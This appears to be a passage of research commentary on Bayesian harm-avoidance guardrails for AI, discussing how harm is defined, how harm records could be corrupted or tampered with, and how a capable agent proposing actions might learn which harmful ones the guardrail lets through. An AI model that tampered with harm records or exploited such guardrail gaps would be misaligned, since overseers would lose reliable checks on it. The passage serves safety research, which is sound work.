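Cohen and Hutter treat everything unprecedented as suspect, so they don't have to define harm. The guardrails need a definition of harm, but the designer could write it in ordinary language and let the posterior cover several interpretations. The system also needs data about harm, and the 2024 paper leaves open how to collect them.

Those data could be corrupted. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. If the recording fails, the data favour the second theory, which is wrong. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. It could then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

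Bengio and colleagues (2026) concede that a definition of harm robust to optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and the predictor does not learn to pursue it as a goal. This reply is weaker if a capable agent proposes the actions, since the agent may learn which harmful actions the guardrail lets through. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem.
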